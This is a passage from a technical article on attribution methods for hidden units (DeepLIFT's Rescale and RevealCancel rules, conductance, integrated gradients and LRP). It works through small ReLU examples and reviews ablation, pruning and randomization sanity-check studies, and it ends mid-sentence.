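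### Units that change at different times

DeepLIFT and conductance part ways when hidden units change at different points along the path. Let one input $x$ rise from 0 to 1 and feed two units:

$$a = x,\qquad b = \max(0,\; 2x - 1),\qquad F = \max(0,\; a + b - 1).$$

| $x$ | $a$ | $b$ | $a + b - 1$ | $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
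| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The Rescale rule uses only the first and last rows. The sum entering the output rises by 2 and the output rises by 1, so both multipliers are $\tfrac12$. Each unit changes by 1, so each gets a score of $\tfrac12$.

Conductance counts a change in a unit only where the output responds to it. The output stays flat until $x = 2/3$, and most of the change in $a$ happens before then, so it adds nothing to $a$'s score. After that point, the gradient with respect to each unit is 1, and $a$ rises by $1/3$ and $b$ by $2/3$, so their scores are $1/3$ and $2/3$.

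The gap can be much wider. If $b$ is $\max(0, 10x - 9)$, it stays at zero until $x = 0.9$ and then rises with slope 10. The endpoints are the same as before, so Rescale still gives each unit $\tfrac12$, but conductance gives $1/11$ to $a$ and $10/11$ to $b$.

Rescale corresponds to a straight path here, from the hidden activations' reference values to their final ones. Along this path, the sum entering the output ReLU changes at a constant rate, so the ReLU's average derivative is exactly $\Delta y / \Delta z$. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) states as a theorem that Rescale is equivalent, at each layer, to integrated gradients applied to that layer alone. Conductance instead follows the curved path that the hidden activations actually take. Ancona and colleagues note that chaining average slopes together doesn't generally give the average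 slope of the whole network, although they found Rescale to be a good approximation of integrated gradients on simple models.

Resetting either $a$ or $b$ to zero takes the output from 1 to 0, so the two units are equally necessary at the final input. Ablation therefore doesn't support conductance's unequal split of $1/11$ and $10/11$, which describes how the output grew as this particular input grew. That description is useful if the inputs along the path from the reference are meaningful, but when the reference is a black image, they are only darkened copies of the photograph.

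Conductance can even assign a nonzero score to a unit whose activation ends at its starting value. Let a unit $h$ rise from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to $\tfrac12$, then fall back to 0 at $x = 1$, which requires only two ReLUs. Let a second unit be $g = 2x$, and let the output be $\max(0, h + g - 1)$. After the output becomes active at $x = \tfrac14$, $h$ gains $\tfrac12$ and then loses 1, so its conductance is $-\tfrac12$, while that of $g$ is $1\tfrac12$. Under Rescale, $h$ gets 0 because its net change is zero, and $g$ gets 1. Resetting $h$ to its reference value doesn't change the output, since $h$ is already at that value.

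The price of keeping hidden scores consistent with input scores is that a unit's conductance depends on activations it no longer has.

### The minimum of two units

Rescale and conductance agree with each other on the next example, but arguably both miss something. Let the output be the smaller of two hidden activations, with $h_1 = 3$, $h_2 = 1$ and both references at zero. A ReLU network can compute the minimum as

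$$F = h_1 - r,\qquad r = \max(0,\; h_1 - h_2).$$

At $(3, 1)$ the ReLU passes its input of 2 through unchanged, so its Rescale multiplier is 1. Unit $h_1$ contributes 3 directly and $-3$ through $r$, for a total of 0. Unit $h_2$ contributes 1, because the two minus signs on its path through $r$ cancel. If the units rise in proportion, conductance also gives $(0, 1)$, because $h_2$ stays smaller than $h_1$ along the whole path. Both methods therefore assign 0 to $h_1$, even though resetting it to zero would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

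DeepLIFT's third rule, RevealCancel, deals with this by separating the positive and negative changes that enter a nonlinearity. Call them $\Delta z^+$ and $\Delta z^-$. It adds them in both possible orders and averages the effect:

$$\Delta y^+ = \tfrac12\big[f(z' + \Delta z^+) - f(z')\big] + \tfrac12\big[f(z' + \Delta z^- + \Delta z^+) - f(z' + \Delta z^-)\big],$$

with the signs exchanged for $\Delta y^-$. Each side then has its own multiplier, $\Delta y^+/\Delta z^+$ or $\Delta y^-/\Delta z^-$.

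For $r$, the positive change is $+3$ from $h_1$ and the negative change is $-1$ from $h_2$.

| Order | Effect of +3 on $r$ | Effect of −1 on $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| Positive first | 0 to 3: +3 | 3 to 2: −1 |
| Negative first | 0 to 2: +2 | 0 to 0: 0 |
| Average | +2.5 | −0.5 |

Since the output subtracts $r$, unit $h_1$ scores $3 - 2.5 = 0.5$ and $h_2$ scores $0.5$.

Adding the units one at a time to the minimum itself gives the same split. If $h_1$ rises first, the output stays at 0 until $h_2$ rises too, so $h_2$ gets the credit, and the reverse holds if $h_2$ rises first. Averaging each unit's credit over all orders gives its Shapley value, a way of sharing a payoff from game theory. With $n$ units there are $n!$ orders, but RevealCancel needs only two at each nonlinearity because it treats all the positive changes as one player and all the negative changes as another, so in general it only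 approximates the Shapley value.

Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the same minimum and call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". Integrated gradients give all the credit to the smaller value because it limits the output. In the example, $h_1$ could fall from 3 to 1 without changing the output. They also worry that Shapley values depend on combinations of input and reference that the network never received in training.

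Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network on simulated DNA to detect binding patterns for two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1. One task was to recognise sequences that contained both patterns, not just one. On this task, gradient times input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule throughout the network sometimes gave a strong TAL1 match a score of zero or less. Using the RevealCancel rule in the fully connected layer corrected these misses.

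RevealCancel can assign contributions to noise. Suppose a unit computes $\max(0, z - 2)$ and receives changes of $+3$ and $-2$ from a zero reference. Their sum is 1, which is below the unit's threshold, so the unit stays off. Rescale assigns no contribution to either change, while RevealCancel assigns $+0.5$ to the positive change and $-0.5$ to the negative one. RevealCancel is right if the changes are real signals that cancel, but wrong if they are random fluctuations. In the DNA network, using RevealCancel in every layer gave noisier scores than using Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel elsewhere.

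Many users never face this choice, because the three other popular implementations listed in the README of kundajelab's *DeepLIFT* software (DeepSHAP, DeepExplain and Captum) do not support RevealCancel.

The scores for the three networks, next to the effect of resetting one unit at a time to its reference, are:

| Method | Saturated $a$ | $a$ and $b = \max(0, 2x-1)$ | Minimum: $h_1$ and $h_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
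| Gradient times activation, LRP-0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1 |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Conductance | 1 | 1/3, 2/3 | 0, 1 |
| Drop in output under reset | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

No conserved score can reproduce the last row, because the drops in the second and third networks sum to 2 while the output changes by 1. RevealCancel does get the ratio right in all three networks. Leino and colleagues question whether conservation is needed here. They point out that game theory has two well-known measures of a voter's power, only one of which satisfies conservation, and that the right choice depends on how independently the voters act.

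### Equivalent networks with different scores

DeepLIFT and LRP can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues object that an attribution method shouldn't do this, and they call the missing property implementation invariance. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) states it as a requirement that scores depend only on the mathematical function. This matters in practice because a network often has more parameters than it needs, so two training runs can reach the same function through different weights, and the explanation could then depend on which run was used.

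Their counterexample consists of two small networks:

$$f = \max\big(0,\; \max(0, x_1) - 1 - \max(0, x_2)\big),$$
$$g = \max\big(0,\; \max(0, x_1 - 1) - \max(0, x_2)\big).$$

When $x_1$ is at least 1, $f$ and $g$ both subtract 1 from it, and their results match. When $x_1$ is below 1, both outputs are zero. For the input $(3, 1)$ and a zero reference, both outputs rise from 0 to 1. In $f$, the sum entering the last ReLU goes from $-1$ to 1, so the multiplier is $\tfrac12$ and Rescale gives the inputs scores of $1.5$ and $-0.5$. In $g$, that sum goes from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 1 and the scores are $2$ and $-1$. Integrated gradients give $1.5$ and $-0.5$ for both networks.

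Sundararajan and colleagues trace the failure to the chain rule, which they say doesn't hold for finite slopes. It does hold when each function in the chain has one input, because the intermediate changes cancel. Problems arise when several units feed into the same nonlinearity, as they do in both networks here.

The objection also doesn't apply to every LRP rule. In a ReLU network, LRP-0 with biases in its denominators is the same as gradient times input, so it gives $(3, -1)$ for both $f$ and $g$. Without the biases in the denominators, LRP-0 gives the same two conflicting results as Rescale.

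The z-plus rule is more vulnerable. Suppose we rewrite the output $x_1$ as $x_1 + u - v$, where $u = v = 10x_2$. The function is unchanged, so $x_2$ still has no effect on it. But at $(1, 1)$, z-plus ignores the negative contribution from $v$ and divides the output between $x_1$ and $u$ in the ratio 1 to 10, so $x_2$ receives $10/11$ of the relevance. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) demonstrates this weakness on the image network VGG19, with each classifier connected to only one part of a composite image. Adding one linear layer that left the function unchanged moved nearly all the z-plus relevance to the disconnected parts.

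The axiom needs restating for hidden neurons because they are part of the implementation. In the rewritten network, $u$ and $v$ receive conductances of 10 and $-10$, but they don't exist in the original. Leino and colleagues proposed a version for single units, called slice invariance. If a unit's activation depends on the input in the same way in two descriptions of a network, and the output depends on that activation in the same way, the unit should get the same score in both. Conductance satisfies this because its formula uses only those two relationships, but DeepLIFT does not. If hidden units with activations 3 and 1 replace the inputs to $f$ and $g$, DeepLIFT gives the first unit a score of 1.5 or 2, depending on how the layers above it arrange the same calculation.

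Defenders of propagation methods reply that these methods are meant to use the network's structure. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) says that doing so gives good explanations with little computation and avoids the erratic gradients of deep networks. The second benefit can't apply to LRP-0 in a ReLU network, where the rule is itself a gradient method. Shrikumar and colleagues, who developed DeepLIFT, conceded in their 2018 paper on neuron importance that it could give "slightly different results" for equivalent networks and may not always be preferable to conductance, even though it is faster. In the example above, $x_2$'s negative score doubles, which is more than a slight difference.

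A partial remedy is to put networks into a standard form before scoring them. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) does this for batch normalization, a layer that shifts and rescales activations. Such a layer can usually be merged with the linear layer next to it without changing the network's function. If a ReLU stands between the two, the method first swaps the normalization and the ReLU, adjusting the ReLU's threshold to compensate.

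This removes one source of arbitrary differences, but others remain. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) identifies one in a newer LRP rule that splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors, which makes the scores depend on the order of multiplication. For $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$, multiplying the first two numbers first gives scores of 6, 6 and 12, while multiplying the last two first gives 12, 6 and 6. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero give each number a score of 8.

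Some objections to DeepLIFT's asymmetry matter less for hidden units. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proves that DeepLIFT can give different scores to two redundant features with identical values, which violates one of the paper's axioms. But if two hidden units have the same activation and the output weights one of them three times as heavily, resetting that one has three times the effect, so unequal scores are correct. Conductance also gives unequal scores in this case.

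### What the reference decides

Apart from the rule for nonlinearities, the reference is DeepLIFT's only crucial setting, according to *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*. It matters for every hidden layer at once, because one reference input determines the reference activation of every unit. In the network with $a = x$ and $b = \max(0, 2x - 1)$, moving the reference changes the hidden scores as follows:

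| Reference $x'$ | Change in output | Rescale ($a$, $b$) | Conductance ($a$, $b$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/3, 2/3 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1/3, 2/3 | 1/3, 2/3 |
| 2 | −3 | −1, −2 | −1, −2 |

The output is zero at both of the first two references, so the total to share is the same, but Rescale divides it differently. The two methods agree from $x' = \tfrac12$ onward because both hidden units then change linearly. With the reference at 2, all the scores are negative, although the network and the input are the same. A negative score means that the unit's change from the reference lowered the output. It does not necessarily mean that the unit opposes the class.

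DeepLIFT and conductance can still miss a saturated unit if the reference is poorly chosen. In the first network of this section, $a$ is already off at the reference $(1, 0)$. Its activation is therefore the same at the reference and the input, so both methods give it a score of 0 instead of 1.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives a medical example of the same problem at the input. A patient with a blood sugar level of zero would be in mortal danger, but with an all-zero reference, integrated gradients assign that measurement no importance. Likewise, with a black reference image, black pixels get no importance, even when they belong to the object. A blurred copy of the image avoids a fixed colour but gives more importance to fine detail, because smooth regions hardly change when blurred. A random image can match the input by chance at some pixels, so it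 works better as one of many references.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference whose output is near zero but warn that this isn't enough. A slightly altered photograph of a microscope can have a zero score for "elephant" and still be full of visual information, which would then affect the explanation. For text, they use all-zero word vectors, which don't correspond to any real text, but training tends to shrink the vectors of unimportant words towards zero.

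The DeepLIFT developers advise choosing a reference that keeps the properties the user doesn't care about and scrambles the ones under study. For DNA, they shuffle the sequence, which preserves its letters but destroys its patterns. In their README, they report that on a small image classifier, a blurred reference highlighted the outlines of objects, while a black one gave more confusing results, perhaps because it also highlighted colour. They describe finding the best reference as an open problem.

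Averaging over several references makes the result less dependent on any one of them. DeepSHAP does this for DeepLIFT, and its scores sum to the output minus the average output over the references. The average still depends on the choice of references. In the table above, averaging the Rescale scores for $x' = 0$ and $x' = \tfrac12$ gives $5/12$ and $7/12$, a split that neither reference produces alone.

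## Predicting ablation effects in an MNIST classifier

DeepLIFT and conductance can disagree in hand-made networks, but that doesn't tell us how often they disagree in a trained network. In 2018, Shrikumar and colleagues compared the two methods on the hidden neurons of a convolutional network that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The network is tiny by today's standards, but few later studies have compared the methods this directly.

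They scored the neurons in the network's first and second convolutional layers, using an all-black image as the reference. For each image and layer, they took the 10% of neurons whose activations differed most from the reference, reset all of them to their reference activations at once, and measured how far the output fell. The output was the top class's logit minus the average logit over all classes. If $S$ is the set of neurons they reset, $C_j$ the score of neuron $j$, and $F_S(x)$ the output after the reset, the error on one image is

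$$\Big|\sum_{j \in S} C_j - \big(F(x) - F_S(x)\big)\Big| .$$

If $S$ were the whole layer, conservation would make this error zero for DeepLIFT and conductance, but it gives no guarantee when $S$ is a tenth of the layer. The comparison also included a cruder score, a neuron's gradient multiplied by its change from the reference.

| Method | Mean error, layer 1 | Mean error, layer 2 | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
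| Conductance, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 | 564 s |
| Conductance, 100 steps | 458.5 | 255.7 | 1,083 s |
| Gradient times difference | 457.3 | 255.3 | 14 s |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale only | 454.4 | 255.1 | 14 s |
| DeepLIFT, default settings | 422.2 | 145.7 | 15 s |

DeepLIFT with its default settings had the smallest error in both layers. Its advantage over conductance was 8% in the first layer and 43% in the second (rank test, $p < 10^{-15}$ for each). More integration steps didn't reduce conductance's error, so a crude approximation of the integral can't explain why it was larger.

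Part of conductance's run time comes from the poor batching mentioned earlier, since each batch held only the interpolation points for a single image. Going from 10 steps to 100 added 519 seconds, or just under 6 seconds per step, so roughly 500 of the 564 seconds at 10 steps appear to be fixed overhead. Without it, 10 steps would take about a minute, which is four times as long as DeepLIFT instead of 37 times.

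### Where the improvement came from

The default settings use Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the fully connected ones. The Rescale-only version differs only in the fully connected layers and does no better than conductance, so RevealCancel accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The gain is probably larger in layer 2 because its scores come almost directly from the fully connected layers, while layer 1's scores must also pass back through a convolutional layer that uses Rescale in both versions.

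RevealCancel's effect is visible in a single ReLU. Suppose two hidden units, $u = 3$ and $v = 2$, both zero at the reference, feed the output $\max(0, u - v)$, which is 1. If the units rise in proportion, the ReLU is active throughout, so gradient times difference, Rescale and conductance all give $u$ a score of 3 and $v$ a score of $-2$. RevealCancel gives them scores of 2 and $-1$.

| Units reset | Actual drop in output | Predicted by the other three | Predicted by RevealCancel |
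|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| $v$ | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

RevealCancel halves the error for $u$ but makes an error for $v$, where the other three make none. Averaged over the two single resets, it is no better than they are. The rule therefore didn't guarantee RevealCancel's success on MNIST, and that success may depend on which neurons the experiment reset. Resetting a random 10% of the layer, or the 10% with the most negative scores, could give a different result.

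The error measure depends only on the sum of the reset neurons' scores, so a method could swap the scores of two neurons in that group and get the same error. The test is therefore little help in deciding which of the two matters more. DeepLIFT's developers ran the test themselves, on a network from the paper that introduced the method, so an independent repeat would be useful.

### Why the other three methods tied

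The tie between Rescale and conductance fits an earlier result for input features. Ancona and colleagues zeroed random sets of $n$ input features and correlated the resulting change in output with the sum of the features' scores. They used 100 random sets for each $n$, increased $n$ from one feature to about 80% of the input, and averaged the correlation over a thousand inputs per dataset. The MNIST experiment on hidden neurons is close to this test with $n$ fixed at a tenth of the layer.

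Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule gave very similar results across image classifiers from small MNIST networks to Inception V3. Theory supports this similarity less strongly than the experiments do. The two methods are equal only layer by layer, as *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) also proves. Sarpong and Commey describe Rescale as converging to integrated gradients as the change in the input becomes small, but the change from a black image to a white digit is not small.

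The agreement broke down on an LSTM, a recurrent network whose gates multiply signals together. Ancona and colleagues give the example

$$h = \max(0,\; x_1 - 1)\cdot\max(0,\; x_2).$$

At the input $(2, 1)$ with a zero reference, $h$ rises from 0 to 1. A version of Rescale that replaces only the slopes of the ReLUs and differentiates the product as usual gives each input a score of 1, for a total of 2, which is twice the change in $h$. Integrated gradients give $3/4$ and $1/4$, which add up to 1. This overcounting by Rescale can't show up in an MNIST classifier without gates.

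The plain gradient did about as well as conductance, which is more surprising because saturation should make it less accurate. The likely reason is that the biases were small compared with the sums entering the ReLUs. Without biases, the three methods would give identical scores for a black reference, as they do in the small bias-free network scored earlier. Small biases would make the scores differ slightly, which seems consistent with the table. Equal average errors don't prove that the individual scores were equal, but I think they suggest that this network hardly saturates as the input changes from black to a digit.

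If so, the experiment provides little evidence about the fault that conductance was designed to fix. Measuring logits instead of probabilities removed another source of saturation, the softmax. Shrikumar and colleagues warn against generalising from the gradient's good result and advise against using gradient times difference in most cases.

### Removing one filter at a time from Inception

The gradient did even better in the ablation study by Dhamdhere and colleagues, which used an Inception model trained on ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. Gradient times activation predicted the effect of removing a single filter better than conductance did, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.79 respectively.

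For each of 100 images, they removed the ten filters with the highest conductance one at a time, by setting each filter's bias to minus infinity so that its ReLU always output zero. They then repeated this with the other scores. The description suggests that each score was tested on its own top ten filters. If so, the correlations come from partly different filters and aren't strictly comparable. Correlation is also a looser standard than the error used on MNIST, because a score that was always twice the true effect would still correlate perfectly with it.

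Single removals inherently favor the gradient, which could reasonably explain conductance's result on Inception but not the tie on MNIST, where a tenth of the layer changed at once. The number of features removed also mattered in Ancona and colleagues' experiments on inputs. Scores from removing one feature at a time were the best at identifying the few most important features, but they became steadily worse at predicting the effect of removing larger sets. On one MNIST network, integrated gradients did better once more than about 20 pixels were removed.

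The gradient isn't always the best predictor of ablation effects, even when neurons are removed one at a time. *Shannon observables* (2025) removed individual neurons from small MNIST classifiers with three hidden layers of five neurons each, and measured the loss of accuracy. A gradient-based score called Taylor saliency had rank correlations with that loss of only 0.20 to 0.30 within each layer. Removing one of five neurons in a layer is a large change, which may partly explain the low correlations. Loss of accuracy also differs from change in a logit, since a neuron can change a logit considerably without changing the predicted class.

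Dhamdhere and colleagues also counted how many filters they had to remove, in order of conductance, before the Inception network changed its prediction. The average was 3.7 out of 5,484 filters, and only 3 of the 100 images required removing more than ten. Removing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the prediction for just 5 images. This is good evidence that conductance identifies filters the network depends on. However, they did not report this count for gradient times activation, which had outperformed conductance.

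### Choosing filters for a new classifier

Conductance did come out ahead of the gradient in the classifier test mentioned earlier, which involved no ablation. Dhamdhere and colleagues chose four sets of five ImageNet classes. One set contained dog breeds, another contained types of boat and ship, and the other two were random. They averaged each filter's score over about 30 training images per class, kept the filters with the highest averages, and trained a simple linear classifier on those filters alone. They then tested it on about 20 new images per class. Accuracy over the four sets was as follows:

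| Score used to choose filters | 5 filters | 10 filters | 15 filters | 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 46.5% | 48.5% | 55.8% | 60.5% |
| Internal influence | 48.5% | 62.2% | 71.4% | 72.5% |
| Gradient times activation | 56.9% | 76.0% | 79.7% | 84.4% |
| Conductance | 68.9% | 81.6% | 86.0% | 87.8% |

Conductance's lead over gradient times activation fell from 12 percentage points with five filters to about 3 with twenty, because the choice of filters matters less when more are selected. On the boats and ships with 15 filters, internal influence beat conductance by about one test image.

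This test avoids the bias towards gradients, but a filter can help a new classifier tell meerkats from toasters even if the original network makes little use of it. The result therefore supports using conductance to find filters that are typical of a class, but is weaker evidence that its scores correctly divide a particular output among the filters. DeepLIFT wasn't in the comparison, so the study doesn't show whether it would have done as well.

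### Later uses of the scores

Later work has mostly judged scores for hidden neurons by how useful they are for other tasks, such as shrinking or merging networks. Lundstrom and colleagues tested only conductance, by zeroing neurons in the image classifier ResNet-152. In a convolutional layer, accuracy collapsed quickly when they removed the neurons with the highest average conductance first. When they started with the lowest, accuracy held up better than with a random order. In the second-to-last layer, the order hardly mattered, which they attributed to importance being spread evenly across that layer. *NeurFlow* (2025) compared several attribution methods for weighting the connections between neurons, including LRP and integrated gradients but not DeepLIFT, and chose integrated gradients.

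DeepLIFT has been used for pruning, which removes the least important parts of a network to reduce the computation it needs. In *Utilizing Explainable AI for Quantization and Pruning of Deep Neural Networks*, Sabih, Hannig and Teich (2020) found that DeepLIFT scores were a better guide than weight size to which filters to remove from ResNet20, a small image classifier, when it wasn't retrained afterwards. In their larger experiment, they cut an AlexNet classifier of flowers to a thirtieth of its parameters, and its accuracy fell from 81.9% to 69.8%. Because they retrained the network between rounds of pruning, this result doesn't isolate the quality of the scores. They preferred DeepLIFT to conductance for its speed and wrote that the two give similar results, but they didn't test them against each other.

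*Model Fusion via Retrofitting* (2025) used conductance and DeepLIFT to decide which neurons should count most when merging separately trained networks into one. In one experiment, two image classifiers each learned a different half of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. With one of the paper's algorithms, the merged network had an accuracy of 51.9% when every neuron counted equally, 78.9% with conductance and 79.0% with DeepLIFT. But when both networks had trained on all the classes, the same algorithm reached 87.0% with equal weights, 74.3% with conductance and 73.4% with DeepLIFT. A score's usefulness for merging is therefore a poor guide to the score's own accuracy.

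Across all its experiments, the paper found that Rescale and conductance performed about equally well, with conductance slightly better in some settings. This is what one would expect from the MNIST errors. The paper computed both methods with Captum, which lacks RevealCancel, so its results don't show whether RevealCancel's advantage would carry over to larger networks.

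## An image classifier with its upper layers randomized

A unit's share of an output should depend on the weights that lead from the unit to that output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, computing the explanation again and comparing it with the original. If the explanation doesn't change, it can't depend on what the network learned.

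This randomization check is usually cascading, which means that it randomizes the learned weights in the output layer first, then also those in the layer below, and so on down to the input. Adebayo and colleagues also randomized single layers while leaving the others intact, and they trained networks on shuffled labels to see whether the explanations would differ from those from networks trained on the real labels. Their networks ranged from small digit classifiers to Inception v3.

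The experiment compared heatmaps over pixels before and after randomization, not scores for hidden units. The plain gradient's heatmaps changed a great deal. Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass, and its heatmaps barely changed no matter how much of the network was randomized. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which has no learned weights.

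For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on whether the similarity measure included the signs of the scores. Without the signs, the rank correlation between the old and new heatmaps stayed high, and the outline of a bird was still visible after many layers were randomized. With the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

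### The rules that ignored the upper layers

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) ran the check on LRP and DeepLIFT. They used the image classifiers VGG-16 and ResNet-50 with 200 ImageNet photographs, and a six-layer network with small photographs. They compared heatmaps using SSIM, which measures how closely two images match in brightness, contrast and local structure, with a score of 1 for identical images.

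The z-plus rule failed because its heatmaps stayed nearly the same even after the randomization had reached the convolutional layers. Deep Taylor decomposition also failed, since it uses z-plus wherever a layer's inputs can't be negative. The alpha-beta rule failed with its most common setting, $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$. With $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 4$, it kept more information from the upper layers of VGG-16, but its heatmaps were noisier and it still did badly on ResNet-50. LRP-0 and DeepLIFT passed. In a ReLU network, LRP-0 is gradient times activation, so it could hardly have failed when the gradient passed.

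Randomizing the last layer sometimes flipped the sign of a whole z-plus heatmap, probably because the explained logit had become negative, which makes every share of it negative. Sixt and colleagues therefore compared each heatmap with both the original and its inverse, and kept the higher similarity.

Another test kept the trained weights and compared the heatmap for the correct class with the heatmap for a randomly chosen class. The two should differ, because the network gives the classes different scores for different reasons. For the failing rules, the SSIM between the two heatmaps was very close to 1, while for the other methods it was between 0.4 and 0.8. For one image, the z-plus explanations of "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost indistinguishable.

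Several researchers had already noticed this class insensitivity and proposed fixes. Sixt and colleagues suggest that it escaped wider attention because most benchmark photographs contain only one kind of object, so a heatmap that highlights the object looks right whichever class the user asked about.

### Why the upper layers drop out

Z-plus uses only positive contributions. Collect the shares it assigns in one layer in a matrix $Z_l$, where column $j$ lists the fractions of upper unit $j$'s relevance that go to each lower unit. Passing relevance down one layer means multiplying by this matrix, and passing it down $k$ layers means multiplying by a chain of them:

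$$R^{(0)} = Z_0\,Z_1 \cdots Z_{k-1}\,R^{(k)} .$$

Every entry is zero or positive, and without biases each column sums to 1. Suppose there are two units per layer and every layer divides relevance in the same way:

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Let class A place one unit of relevance on the first top unit, and class B place one on the second. The scores further down are then:

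| Layers below the top | Scores for class A | Scores for class B | Difference | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.838 |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.39 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.984 |
| 3 | 0.583, 0.417 | 0.556, 0.444 | 0.027 | 0.9986 |
| 4 | 0.5749, 0.4251 | 0.5668, 0.4332 | 0.0081 | 0.9999 |

After $k$ layers, the two columns differ by $0.3^k$ in each entry. Both top units send at least 0.4 of their relevance to the first lower unit and at least 0.3 to the second, so 0.7 of it is distributed identically for both classes. Only the remaining 0.3 depends on the class, and the next layer distributes 0.7 of that identically too. As $k$ grows, both sets of scores approach $(4/7, 3/7)$.

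If the logit for class B were twice as large, both of its scores would double, but the ratio between them would stay the same. Scale is all that the upper layers can still change. A matrix whose columns all point in one direction has rank 1, and Sixt and colleagues proved that long products of non-negative matrices tend to such a matrix under mild conditions. Their proof goes as follows:

1. Multiply the first $n$ matrices together and let $s_n$ be the cosine of the widest angle between any two columns of the product. If $s_n$ reaches 1, all the columns point in the same direction.
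2. Multiplying by one more matrix replaces each column with a blend of the old columns, with no negative weights. The blends lie inside the cone that the old columns span, so the widest angle can't grow. Therefore $s_n$ never falls, and because a cosine can't exceed 1, it must settle at some limit.
3. Suppose that this limit is below 1. If some pair of columns stays closer together than the widest pair, blending them raises $s_n$ by at least a fixed factor. If all pairs are about equally far apart, blending still raises it, because vectors that point in different directions partly cancel when added, so their sum is shorter than their lengths combined.
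4. Either way, $s_n$ grows by a fixed factor infinitely often and eventually passes 1, which is impossible. The limit must therefore be 1.
5. The argument fails only if the blending dies out, which requires the matrices to approach one with a column of zeros or with two columns at right angles. The theorem excludes both cases.

Two non-negative columns are orthogonal only when no row has a nonzero entry in both, which here means that two upper units draw on entirely different lower units. This is rare in a fully connected layer, but in a convolutional layer with 1×1 filters, units at different positions never share inputs, so the scores align only within each position. Overlapping 3×3 filters mix neighbouring positions, though more slowly than a fully connected layer. The last stage of ResNet-50 has only 7×7 positions, so a few layers of these filters are enough to mix the whole picture.

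The theorem covers an infinite chain of matrices that converge to a limit, and it gives no rate that would show whether VGG-16's 16 layers of weights are enough for the columns to line up. Sixt and colleagues therefore simulated chains of random matrices with sizes like those in VGG-16. The columns lined up exponentially fast, and after seven multiplications they agreed to within floating-point precision, even when half of the entries were zero.

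The theorem doesn't cover the alpha-beta rule with $\beta > 0$, because the rule's matrices have negative entries. Suppose each unit has one positive and one negative contribution. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the columns could be $(2, -1)$ and $(-1, 2)$. They still sum to 1, but the difference between classes triples at every layer instead of shrinking. In experiments, the rule nevertheless loses the class in VGG-16 and ResNet-50, probably because of averaging. A unit in a real network has hundreds of inputs or more, so each input receives a small share of its relevance, and differences between classes tend to cancel when a lower unit adds up many such shares.

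LRP-0 has no such limit on its shares, because its denominators can be close to zero. The resulting large shares of opposite sign preserve the class information.

### What happens to a hidden unit's score

The more layers there are above a hidden unit, the less its score depends on the class. In the table, the first unit directly below the top scores 0.7 for class A and 0.4 for class B. Four layers down, the corresponding unit scores 0.5749 and 0.5668, a difference of about 1.4%. Someone who uses z-plus to find the early channels that support "Persian cat" will get almost the same list for "spaniel", with scores that differ mainly in overall scale.

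The scores in early layers still depend on the picture, because the shares come from the activations it produces, and on the weights of nearby layers. They identify active units with strong positive connections upward, which may be useful to know. But they don't explain why the network chose one class over another, and this problem gets worse the further a unit is from the output.

To measure how quickly this happens in a real network, Sixt and colleagues replaced the relevance at some upper layer with two random vectors and passed each of them down by the usual rule. At every layer below, they computed the cosine similarity of the two results:

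$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert} .$$

A value of 1 means that the relative scores in that layer no longer depend on what was passed down from the layers above. The experiment used five random vectors for each of the 200 images, which gave 1,000 paths through each network. Because the measure applies at every layer, it gives more information about hidden units than a comparison of pixel heatmaps does.

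All the methods except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, although the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 4$ converged less strongly on VGG-16. Z-plus was among the fastest to converge, and its median similarity was above 0.999999 even in the six-layer network.

At a cosine similarity of 0.99, the upper layers could still affect the scores somewhat. Two unit vectors with that similarity differ by a vector of length 0.14, which is enough to reorder units with small scores. At 0.999999, the length is about 0.0014. In convolutional layers, the measure also compares the channels at each position separately, so the upper layers could still move relevance from one part of the picture to another even when the similarity is high.

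### Why DeepLIFT passes

DeepLIFT can track positive and negative contributions in separate streams, $r^+$ and $r^-$, but its rule for linear layers lets each stream feed the other. For units that have risen above their reference activation, the positive stream one layer down is

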